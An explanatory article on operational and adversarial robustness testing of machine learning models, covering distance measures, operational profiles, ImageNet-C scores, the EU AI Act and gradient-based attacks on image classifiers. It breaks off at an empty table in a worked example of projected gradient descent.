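# Operational and adversarial robustness testing of machine learning models

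## What a robustness test consists of

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell from its code how it will treat an input unlike those examples, so people have to test it before relying on it. In a robustness test, testers change inputs that the model should handle and check whether it still performs well. The changes may imitate problems that occur in ordinary use, such as bad weather or a failing sensor, or they may be deliberately chosen to make the model fail.

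Robustness has been an active research area since Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples, according to *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026). An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model fails on it, although the correct answer is still the same. Robustness tests have more in common than definitions of robustness do. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, collected about 35,800 papers from roughly a decade, summarised 380 of them, and found the notion of robustness ill-defined, with different subfields using the word in different ways.

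### The parts of a test

Suppose a car carries a camera and a model $M$ that labels pictures of road signs as "stop", "give way", "speed limit 50" and so on. Fog may cover the road, or dirt may collect on the lens. An attacker may also put a sticker on a sign, choosing the sticker's shape and position so that $M$ mislabels the sign.

The input space is the set of all inputs the model can accept. For this classifier, this is every grid of pixels of the right size, most of which are not pictures of anything. A test starts from one point in that space, the seed $t$, such as a clear photograph of a 50 sign. A perturbation is any change to the seed, large or small, random or chosen. It produces a new input $x$, which Paul and colleagues call a mutant of the seed.

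The tester also needs some way of saying how far $x$ lies from $t$, written $\|x,t\|$. Tocchetti and colleagues describe three common distances for images. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. They can disagree badly. Take a small grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, 1,024 in all, with brightness running from 0 to 1:

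| Perturbation | $L_0$ | $L_2$ | $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin fog brightens all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 | 1,024 | 3.20 | 0.1 |
| Dirt on the lens darkens 200 pixels by 0.3 | 200 | 4.24 | 0.3 |
| A sticker changes 40 pixels by 0.8 | 40 | 5.06 | 0.8 |

The sticker is the smallest of these changes by the first measure and the largest by the other two. A limit of 0.1 in $L_\infty$ allows the fog but excludes the sticker, while a limit of 50 pixels in $L_0$ does the reverse. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little unless it specifies the distance measure.

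A robustness test also needs a test oracle, the rule that determines whether an output counts as a failure. For a classifier, Paul and colleagues suggest counting a failure on $x$ when $M(x) \neq M(t)$. A model that writes text or code can give many acceptable outputs, so for such models they propose counting a failure when the two outputs are at least a chosen distance $\delta$ apart.

This kind of oracle can miss errors. If the classifier labels both the clear 50 sign and the foggy one as 80, the outputs agree and the oracle records no failure. Comparing each output with the true label catches the error. Testers can also drop the seeds that the model already gets wrong. *Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026), an earlier version of the same work, reports that Szegedy's team did this when they averaged the size of their perturbations.

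Finally, a rule has to turn many results into a score. Where an algorithm hunts for a failing input $x_t$ near each seed $t$ in a test set $T$, a common score is the average distance it had to travel:

$$D = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\|x_t, t\|$$

A larger $D$ means that the failures the algorithm can find are further from the seeds. The algorithm doesn't always find a failure, so testers also report the share of seeds on which it succeeded. The two figures should be reported together because an algorithm that is allowed to make bigger changes will usually succeed more often.

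The other common score compares accuracy on unchanged inputs with accuracy on changed ones. A smaller drop means better robustness, as Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A pass or fail verdict requires a tolerance set beforehand. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes such a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The tester picks a type and strength of perturbation, applies it to the test data, runs the model, and compares the result with the model's normal behaviour. If the difference is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If the difference is slightly above the tolerance, the tester can weaken the perturbation until the model passes, which shows what strength it withstands. If the difference is far above, there is little point in continuing.

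Suppose the sign classifier labels 970 of 1,000 clear photographs correctly, but only 925 after the tester adds fog to them. Accuracy has dropped by 4.5 percentage points, so the model passes if the tolerance is 5 points. But if the set has only 20 stop signs, all labeled correctly in clear weather, and 10 of the 45 new errors are on stop signs, the model passes despite missing half the stop signs in fog. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another, as this one does when judged by overall accuracy rather than by accuracy on stop signs.

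### Ordinary use and attack

Operational robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when the conditions of ordinary use vary, for example because of fog or a dirty lens, and nobody is trying to make it fail. Many authors call this natural or non-adversarial robustness. Tocchetti and colleagues mention a real case in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving software mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A test usually works through scenarios, which are parts of the input space that each match one operating condition, such as driving in rain. How much a failure matters depends partly on the operational profile, which is how likely each kind of input is to occur in use.

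Adversarial robustness is how well a model withstands inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. The attacker's sticker is one example, and Tocchetti and colleagues cite a real experiment in which stickers on the ground fooled Tesla's Autopilot. A test of adversarial robustness needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and may change.

Both notions fit under one official definition. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, a 2021 report from the two main international standards bodies on how to assess neural networks, defines robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances". The European standards body CEN approved the report in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). No system could meet that definition literally, since no classifier can label a sign buried in snow, so it is usable only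 once someone specifies the circumstances. Paul and colleagues use the circumstances to distinguish operational robustness, where conditions vary naturally, from adversarial robustness, where an adversary is at work.

An image alone may not show whether a perturbation was accidental or deliberate. Mud from a passing lorry and paint from an attacker could leave the same blotch on the same sign, and the oracle would apply the same check to both images. But nobody chooses where the mud lands, whereas an attacker can consider many positions for the paint and pick one that makes the model fail. The rest of the test need not change. The Awadid and Robert toolkit includes blur from camera shake and lines of dead pixels alongside attack algorithms, as perturbations for the same kind of test.

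### The same line in European law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes accidents from attacks in much the same way. Article 15 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Paragraph 4, as worded in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and it mentions adversarial examples by name.

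The Act calls the first half robustness and the second cybersecurity, so legal "robustness" corresponds roughly to operational robustness alone. But cybersecurity under paragraph 5 also covers tampering with training data and theft of confidential information. And one of the Act's recitals, the non-binding explanations at its head, still puts resistance to attack under "technical robustness", which Nolte and colleagues think is left over from an earlier draft. They also note that the wording is stricter about accidents ("as resilient as possible") than about attacks ("resilient"). They attribute this to a provider having more control over its own system's faults than over other people's attacks.

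None of this binds providers of high-risk systems yet. An amending regulation moved the deadlines, and the law firm Garrigues reports that it came into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as education and employment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026.

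*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that Article 15 can't be tested against as it stands, because its provisions set general aims without parameters, metrics or thresholds. The paper divides the missing information into "robustness of what", meaning the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and "robustness to what", meaning the changes it has to survive. Two medical studies illustrate the problem, both using the same broad type of neural network to detect disease in images. In the kidney cancer study, researchers ran six attack methods at three strengths each. In the tuberculosis study, researchers trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. Both teams could say they had tested robustness, although one tested it against attacks and the other against a change in where the images came from.

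The criticism seems right about the Act taken alone. Paragraph 4 gives testers a very broad class of perturbations but no distance, oracle or tolerance. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act also requires "consistent" performance without specifying how to measure it. Paragraph 3 obliges providers to declare their accuracy metrics but lets them choose the metrics. A single law for credit scoring and medical devices probably could not have been much more specific, and the Act leaves the detail to technical documents called harmonised standards. The law presumes that a system which conforms to these standards complies with the matching requirements.

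Those standards are late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, the European Parliament reports. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of work on a separate European standard for robustness. A cybersecurity standard is further along and was out in draft by June 2026. Its summary in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes adversarial examples, so the standards are treating these under cybersecurity, separately from robustness, as the law does.

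Even finished standards may not fully specify what a robustness test must include. The Commission's research centre wants a few requirements that hold across all sectors and are still clear enough to apply, but Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. They propose adding domain-specific standards and a shared, regularly updated collection of good test methods. For now, providers have to decide most parts of the test themselves.

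### When a test input is valid

A failure counts as evidence against the model only if the test input is valid. A valid input belongs to the domain under test, and the tester knows its correct answer. The photograph of a 50 sign in thin fog is valid because cars do drive in such fog and a person looking at the picture would still say 50.

Suppose the tester mirrors a photograph of a "turn left" sign and keeps the old label. The arrow now points right, so a model that outputs "turn right" is correct, but the oracle records a failure. The input is invalid with the old label, though the tester could make it valid by correcting the expected answer.

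Keeping the changed input close to the original does not prevent such mistakes. A few strokes of paint can turn the 30 on a sign into an 80, which changes the correct answer but very few pixels, while the fog in the table changes every pixel and leaves the answer the same. Text has a more basic problem. Paul and colleagues point out that an image with added noise is still an image, but a sentence with added noise may no longer be a sentence, in which case there is no right answer for the oracle to use.

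Excluding invalid inputs still leaves far more than anyone could run, so the designer of a robustness test must decide two things. The first is which inputs count, such as foggy mornings in proportion to how often they occur, or every sticker that an attacker could print. The second is whether to use the model under test to choose them. A tester can add fog to a thousand photographs without running the classifier, which makes the test generation model-independent. Alternatively, the tester can run the classifier after each change to a sticker's position and use the shift in its output to decide where to move the sticker next.

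## Robustness across the conditions a model will meet in use

### Which conditions, and how often

Suppose the maker of the car with the sign classifier intends it for public roads in one country, day and night, in any weather except snow. These conditions make up the car's operational design domain, the set of conditions under which its specification requires it to work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the car industry, where a domain restricts an automated car to certain places, weather and times of day. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar definition for any AI-based system.

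A list of permitted ranges does not fully describe a domain, because the limit on one condition can depend on another. The maker might accept speeds up to 130 km/h and visibility down to 50 metres, but not both at once. Christensen and colleagues call the parameters and their ranges the domain's taxonomy, and the relations between parameters its ontology.

A scenario narrows some of these ranges. For driving at night in rain, the time must be between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and rainfall and cloud cover must both be above zero. Speed, road type and everything else can still vary.

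Testers need the operational profile to know how often fog occurs, because the domain only specifies whether it can. Two cities can share a domain but have different profiles if one has fog on 5% of drives and the other on 20%. A profile is a probability distribution over the input space, written $Op(x)$, so it can also capture much finer differences than fog versus clear weather.

The idea comes from ordinary software engineering. Musa (1996), in *The Operational Profile*, dates it to 1987 and says it was meant to make tests resemble real use, so that the reliability measured in testing would reflect real use. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, also applied it to development, recommending that effort be divided among a system's functions according to how much people use them.

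### Domains from experts and domains from data

Experts usually write the domain down early in development, often as a table of ranges. Christensen and colleagues think this works when people understand the system's surroundings well. But some relations between parameters, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to state in advance. Their method builds the domain from recorded data instead.

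Each record is a point $x_i$ in a space with one axis per parameter, such as altitude or speed. Around each point they place a function $\alpha_i(x)$, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine all $N$ functions into one score for any condition $x$:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

A condition near two records, with local scores of 0.6 and 0.5, gets an overall score of $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. A condition belongs to the domain if its overall score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers hold back some records and decide how often the method may wrongly exclude a genuine condition, say 10%. If they also have examples of conditions outside the domain, the algorithm narrows the functions that contribute most at those points until the scores there fall below a fixed limit.

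They tested the method on two parts of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical manoeuvres (622,110 recorded states) and one for horizontal manoeuvres (385,925). They knew the true domain, so they could check the results. With the 10% setting, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted belonged to the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the points in the domain for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recorded states did not cover large areas of the domain.

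Those mistakes are the safer kind. The obvious alternative, a convex hull (the tightest convex shape around the data), wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded. The new method accepted 4.2% of the points from that region, and 0.55% once it had records from there as examples of what to leave out.

However, the data only cover conditions that a system has already encountered. The method includes dangerous conditions in the domain if they were recorded and excludes harmless ones that were not, so Christensen and colleagues offer it as a supplement to expert judgement. It also merges repeated records of the same condition, so a state that aircraft passed through a thousand times counts once. That is right for a domain, but a profile needs to show how often each condition occurs.

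### Testing scenario by scenario

According to Paul and colleagues, testers usually assess operational robustness by identifying scenarios, building a set of test inputs for each, running the model on every set, and comparing its performance across them. The scenarios can come from the system's requirements, from faults that might occur in the system or its surroundings, or from inputs on which the model has already failed. Scenarios based on past failures expose weak spots quickly, but testing only these reveals little about how the model performs in the rest of the domain.

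Testers can build a test set for fog by selecting the foggy images from a large collection of real photographs. If each photograph is labelled with its weather, time and place, they can reuse the collection for other scenarios, including combinations such as fog at night. Paul and colleagues organised Java programming tasks this way in a data set called ScenEval. When the collection has too few examples of a condition, as is usual for dangerous ones, testers have to transform ordinary inputs, for instance by adding artificial fog to clear photographs.

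Both approaches make the comparison in the last step uncertain. Real foggy photographs may come mostly from early mornings or river valleys, so a drop in accuracy may not be due to the fog. Artificial fog keeps the signs and the light the same in both sets, but it may not affect the model the way real fog does.

Accuracy in each scenario is a macro measure, since it covers a whole region of the input space. A requirement such as "at least 90% accuracy in all weather" is a macro requirement. A micro measure concerns the surroundings of a single input, such as how far a tester has to change one photograph before the model fails on it. Paul and colleagues define a micro measure for ordinary use by allowing only changed inputs that still belong to the scenario. If $D^s$ is the part of the input space for scenario $s$, the distance from seed $t$ to the nearest failure is

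$$\Delta_{D^s}(t,M)=\min_{x\in D^s}\{\|x,t\| : M \text{ fails on } x\}$$

Macro and micro results can conflict. A model may label 95% of foggy photographs correctly even though slightly thicker fog would make it mislabel most of them.

### ImageNet-C and its scores

The best-known macro benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released in 2019. For this and a companion benchmark they used 75 algorithms that modify photographs, with each kind of corruption at five strengths. Paul and colleagues set out the scores. The basic one is the chance of a correct label, averaged over the set $C$ of corruptions:

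$$CR(M)=\mathbb{E}_{c\in C}\bigl[P_{x\in D}\bigl(M(c(x))=l(x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of clean images, $c(x)$ is the corrupted version of $x$, and $l(x)$ is its true label. Some corruptions are harder than others for every model, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared each model $M$ with a baseline $B$, the older classifier AlexNet. Let $E^M_{i,c}$ be the error rate of $M$ under corruption $c$ at strength $i$. The corruption error is

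$$CE^M=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}E^M_{i,c}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}E^B_{i,c}}$$

A model can score well on this simply by being more accurate on everything, clean images included. A relative version therefore subtracts the clean error rate first, so that only the deterioration counts:

$$\text{Relative } CE^M=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(E^M_{i,c}-E^M_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}{\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(E^B_{i,c}-E^B_{\text{clean}}\bigr)}$$

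Suppose the baseline gets 40% of clean images wrong, and 60% under both fog and blur when averaged over the five strengths. A newer model gets 20% wrong on clean images, 30% in fog and 48% under blur. Its corruption error is $(30/60 + 48/60)/2 = 0.65$, and its relative corruption error is $(10/20 + 28/20)/2 = 0.95$. The low corruption error mostly reflects the newer model's better accuracy on clean images. On average, corruption raises its error rate almost as much as the baseline's.

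Later researchers adopted the transformations more often than the scores. One study surveyed by Paul and colleagues applied some of the ImageNet-C corruptions to an object detector. Another used a generative model to alter faces in 13 ways, including age and hair colour, to test face recognition. Researchers have also tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with task descriptions translated into French and back. These studies mostly compare performance between scenarios. Hendrycks and Dietterich's was the only work Paul and colleagues found that combined the results into a single measure of operational robustness.

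Any overall measure needs weights, and both corruption-error formulas give every corruption the same weight. Equal weights are reasonable for a public benchmark, whose designers can't know where people will use the models, but less so for a carmaker that knows where its cars will be driven.

### One model, several error rates

Suppose the sign classifier mislabels 20% of signs in fog and 1% in clear weather, and fog makes up 5% of use. Weighting each error rate by the profile gives the error rate to expect in use:

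$$0.05 \times 20\% + 0.95 \times 1\% = 1.95\%$$

The plain average of the two scenarios is 10.5%, and the worst scenario has an error rate of 20%. If the maker starts selling the car in a foggier region, only the weighted figure changes:

| Measure | Fog is 5% of use | Fog is 20% of use |
|---|---|---|
| Error weighted by the profile | 1.95% | 4.8% |
| Unweighted average | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Worst scenario | 20% | 20% |

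An insurer who wants to know how many signs the whole fleet will misread needs the weighted figure. For someone who commutes through a foggy valley, the 20% figure for fog matters more. The weighted figure can also hide a serious weakness in any condition that is rare enough. The worst-scenario figure reveals that weakness, requires no profile, and is the right one for deciding whether the car should drive in fog at all. The unweighted average is useful for ranking models when nobody knows the profile, but it predicts the error rate in use only if fog and clear weather are equally common.

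The unweighted average and the worst case also depend on how testers divide up the scenarios. Suppose they split fog into thin and thick fog. Thin fog makes up four-fifths of the total and has a 14% error rate, while thick fog has a 44% error rate. The error rate over all fog is still 20%, so the weighted average is still 1.95%, but the unweighted average rises to 19.7% and the worst case to 44%. A developer could also hide a high error rate in one scenario by merging it with an easier one.

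The profile also affects which improvements are worth making, as Musa argued about development effort. With 5% fog, halving the error rate in fog lowers the overall error rate by 0.5 percentage points, about the same as the 0.475 points from halving it in clear weather. With 20% fog, the reductions are 2 points and 0.4 points.

Testers can collect similar numbers of examples for each scenario and then weight the results by the profile, so the test set itself need not match the profile. If 1,000 photographs were collected in proportion to use, only 50 would show fog, and the estimate of the fog error rate would have a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. With 500 foggy photographs, the standard error would be under 2 points.

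### Adding up small regions of the input space

Fog and clear weather are very large regions, and a single error rate for each says little about where within them the model fails. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, apply the same weighted sum to thousands of tiny regions, called cells. Paul and colleagues describe all existing work on operational robustness as macro, but this method is an exception, since it builds an overall figure out of micro evidence. The quantity it estimates is the probability that the model mislabels the next input:

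$$\lambda=\int I\{M \text{ mislabels } x\}\,Op(x)\,dx$$

where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Their main example is a challenge problem from the rail company Siemens Mobility. Its inputs are points in a square of side 1, which might stand for red and green traffic lights.

The method first divides the square into cells small enough for each to have a single correct label. The smallest distance between points with different labels was 0.004013, so the study used cells with sides of 0.004, giving a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells. The method also needs such a gap to exist in real problems. In the image data sets that earlier researchers checked, the safe radius around each image was three to seven times larger than the perturbations usual in robustness studies.

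Next they estimate $Op_i$, the probability that an input falls in cell $i$. They place a smooth bump over every recorded point, average the bumps to get a density, and multiply the density at the cell's centre by the cell's area. This resembles the method of Christensen and colleagues, except that it counts repeated points.

Then comes the failure rate $\lambda_i$ within each cell. A cell takes its correct label from the recorded points in it. If those points have conflicting labels, Zhao and colleagues assume that the model always fails there. If the cell is empty, they run the model on random points inside it and take the majority answer as correct. With a label in place, they sample random points in the cell and count the share that the model gets wrong. (This share is one minus the cell's probabilistic robustness, the probability that the model's answer stays right under random perturbation.)

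Finally, they add up the cells:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

The fog calculation is this formula with $m=2$. Since both factors are estimates, the method also calculates the variance of the total and uses it to give a 97.5% confidence upper bound on the true error rate.

They applied the method to the Siemens problem, to two more artificial data sets, and to the standard image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects and animals):

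| Data set | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by profile | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens problem | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% | 0.53% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% | none |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% | none |

In the Siemens problem, the boundary between the classes runs through the middle of the square. The model makes most of its errors there, and inputs are also common there, so the profile raises the estimate by almost two-thirds. On MNIST, the profile cuts the estimate to about a third of the plain average. On CIFAR-10, it barely changes the estimate because the profile is nearly flat.

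The gap between the estimate and the ordinary test error is harder to accept. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data follow the profile. If the test set does too, its error rate is already a fair estimate of $\lambda$. But that error rate is almost four times the new estimate on the Siemens problem and nearly ten times on the sparse data set. They attribute the low estimates to the models' robustness. The treatment of empty cells may be another reason. If a model is wrong throughout an empty cell, the majority vote treats its wrong answer as correct, and the cell's failure rate comes out as zero. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption where a model performs very badly, and suggest paying people to label such regions.

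The upper bounds also look too tight. They match the published formula only if the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations. If it does contain variances, the bound for the Siemens problem should be about 0.9% instead of 0.49%. The weighted sum is sound, but these numbers are better read as a demonstration of the method than as evidence that the models are reliable.

### When nobody knows the profile

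All of this requires a profile, which developers often don't have. Training data are a poor guide to it because developers tend to collect similar amounts for every class so that the model learns them all.

Estimating a profile costs less than estimating accuracy because it requires no labels. A carmaker can record what its existing cars encounter without paying anyone to identify the signs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extend the cell method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They add that developers can start with data from similar products, fill the gaps with simulation, and have experts adjust the weights.

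Testers can also check how much a wrong profile would affect their estimate. Software engineers have studied this for conventional programs. Pasquini, Crespo and Matrella (1996), in *Sensitivity of reliability-growth models to operational profile errors vs. testing accuracy*, used a system whose faults they knew in advance. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, introduced errors into the profiles of randomly generated programs. If fog makes up a share $f$ of the sign classifier's use, its error rate is $1\% + 19\% \times f$, so each extra percentage point of fog adds 0.19 points. Someone who only knows that fog makes up between 5% and 20% of use can report an error rate between 1.95% and 4.8%, which seems more honest than a single figure based on a guess.

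Even a good profile goes out of date when the seasons change or the product reaches new customers. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating it from the stream of inputs during use, and using an algorithm to detect sudden changes. Updating the weights is then simple arithmetic if testers kept the error rate for each scenario. But the error rates may also change. For example, fog in a new country comes with unfamiliar road signs, and reweighting the old results won't account for them.

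Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, attach a second probability to a safety guarantee to show whether it still applies when the environment changes. They record a system in its original environment and estimate a range for how often its vision component makes each kind of error. From those ranges they calculate a worst-case probability that the whole system stays safe. When the environment changes, they collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates still lie within the old ranges. If fog raises the error rates, this second probability falls, and users can see that the guarantee has weakened. In two simulated tasks, this check reliably distinguished changed environments from the original one.

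### Too many cells

The Siemens problem has two dimensions, each split into 250 divisions, which gives 62,500 cells. Three dimensions split the same way would give 15.6 million cells. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions, and the number of cells would have 2,456 digits.

For the image data sets, Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a second neural network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They estimated the profile in this compressed space and tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At their reported speed of 6.74 seconds per cell, the CIFAR-10 run takes about 43 hours. They suggest choosing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the model always fails in the remaining cells. This assumption is suitably cautious, but it adds one percentage point to the estimated error rate, so the estimate can't support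 a claim that the rate is below 1%.

Dong and colleagues pick $k$ recorded images at random instead, estimate the failure rate $\lambda_i$ in a small region around each, and weight the results by the profile:

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated probability of region $i$. This makes the cost manageable, but it appears to count the profile twice. If the recorded images already follow the profile, as the method assumes, common conditions already turn up more often in the random sample, and the weights then favour them again. In the fog example, weights of 0.05 and 0.95 on a sample that already contains 5% fog would give an error rate of about 1.05% instead of 1.95%. Equal weights would be correct for such a sample. The profile weights make sense only if the images come evenly from the whole domain.

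Experiments by Dong and colleagues show why it helps to combine accuracy with local failure rates. Adding adversarial examples to the training data lowered the estimated failure rate on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 and for a simulated underwater vehicle. For a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign, it reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a loss of that size can make the model less reliable overall, even though it has become more stable around each input.

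### From a model to a whole system

Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ would not show how safe the car is. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, argues that safety is a property of the whole system. A car may have a map that lists speed limits or a driver who can take over, and a test of the classifier covers neither. Some errors also matter far more than others. Reading a red light as green is much more dangerous than reading green as red, which mostly wastes time.

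Dong and colleagues connect the two levels with methods from conventional safety engineering. For the underwater vehicle, which inspects structures such as oil pipelines, they examined what would happen if data passed between components were wrong, late or missing. If the classifier mislabelled an object, for example, the path planner could receive a wrong value and steer the vehicle too close to a pipeline. They arranged such chains of events in a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the probability of an accident from the classifier's error rate, or to work back from a tolerable accident rate to the error rate that the classifier must achieve.

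The calculation depends heavily on whether failures occur together. Suppose the car photographs each sign three times and goes with the majority. If errors in fog were independent, with a 20% chance each time, the car would misread 10.4% of signs:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

But all three photographs show the same sign in the same fog. If the model always reads all three correctly or misreads all three, the car misreads 20% of signs, just as it would with one photograph. The definition of $\lambda$ assumes that successive inputs are independent, so we can't tell from the model's error rate which of these figures is closer to the truth. Finding out requires testing the model on sequences of images from real drives.

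Engineers also need to decide what accident rate is tolerable. Dong and colleagues propose using human performance as the standard, which for the underwater vehicle means the performance of divers and operators of remote-controlled craft. They acknowledge there may be too little data on how often those people make mistakes, and urge the industry to start collecting it. Their safety argument covers only object classification, and leaves out whether the vehicle locates objects correctly, detects them in time and keeps track of them.

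## Robustness to adversarial perturbations

A model's error rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an attacker could do, because an attacker can choose inputs that rarely occur in ordinary use. If one sticker design in a million makes a traffic-sign classifier read a 50 sign as 80, the attacker only has to find that one. Tests of adversarial robustness therefore search for the worst input within stated limits.

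### The threat model and three worst-case questions

The limits come from the threat model. For the sign classifier, a tester might assume that the attacker has a complete copy of the model, can change every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and will accept any wrong label, which makes the attack untargeted. The attack would be targeted if the attacker needed the model to output a specific label, such as "80".

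*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the changes an attacker may make as a set $S$ of perturbations. In research on images, $S$ usually contains every perturbation no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$. For CIFAR-10, the most common choice is to measure size by $L_\infty$ distance and set $\varepsilon = 8/255$ (about 0.031), a change people can barely see.

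Take a seed $t$ with correct label $y$, which the model $M$ labels correctly. A tester may want to know whether any failure exists within distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\exists\, x\in[0,1]^d:\quad \|x,t\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ M(x)\neq y$$

Here $d$ is the number of pixels, and $[0,1]^d$ keeps every brightness between 0 and 1. Alternatively, the tester may ask how far away the nearest failure is:

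$$\Delta(t,M)=\min_{x}\{\|x,t\| : M(x)\neq y\}$$

This is the nearest-failure distance used earlier for scenarios, without requiring that $x$ belong to a scenario. Paul and colleagues describe everything closer than $\Delta$ as a safe zone, in which the model doesn't fail. A failure exists within distance $\varepsilon$ exactly when $\Delta\le\varepsilon$, so knowing $\Delta$ is enough to answer the existence question for every $\varepsilon$.

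Neither formula helps an algorithm decide where to look, because "no failure here" gives no hint about which way to go. Most attacks therefore look for the allowed change that raises the loss most. The loss $L$ is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBENCH*, write the problem in this form:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(t+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)$$

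Here $\delta$ is the change to the seed, $\theta$ stands for the model's learned parameters, and $\arg\max$ means the $\delta$ at which $L$ is largest. The loss $L$ is usually cross-entropy, $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.11 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 2.30 when $p_y$ is 0.1.

High loss is only a proxy for misclassification. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to three labels, the first of which is correct. If one perturbed image produces probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the model classifies it correctly with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. If another produces 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the model misclassifies it, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that selects images only by highest loss would choose the first and miss the misclassification.

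The answers to all three questions also don't depend on how common the failures are. One failing image among billions of allowed ones is enough to change the answers, but it would barely affect the model's probabilistic robustness.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient of the loss, which shows for every pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

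$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_S\Bigl(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y;\theta)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. The projection $\Pi_S$ moves any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the nearest allowed value. (The attack climbs the loss, despite its name, which refers to descending the negative of the loss.)

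Suppose a picture has just two pixels, both with brightness 0.5, and the classifier only chooses between "50" and "80". Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes to the pixels, and let $m$ be the score for "50" minus the score for "80":

$$m = 0.5 - 5a - b + 40ab$$

The picture shows a 50 sign, so the model is right while $m$ is positive. The cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, which rises as $m$ falls. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.04$, PGD proceeds as follows:

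| Step | Change to first pixel | Change to second pixel | Lead of "50" ($m$) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
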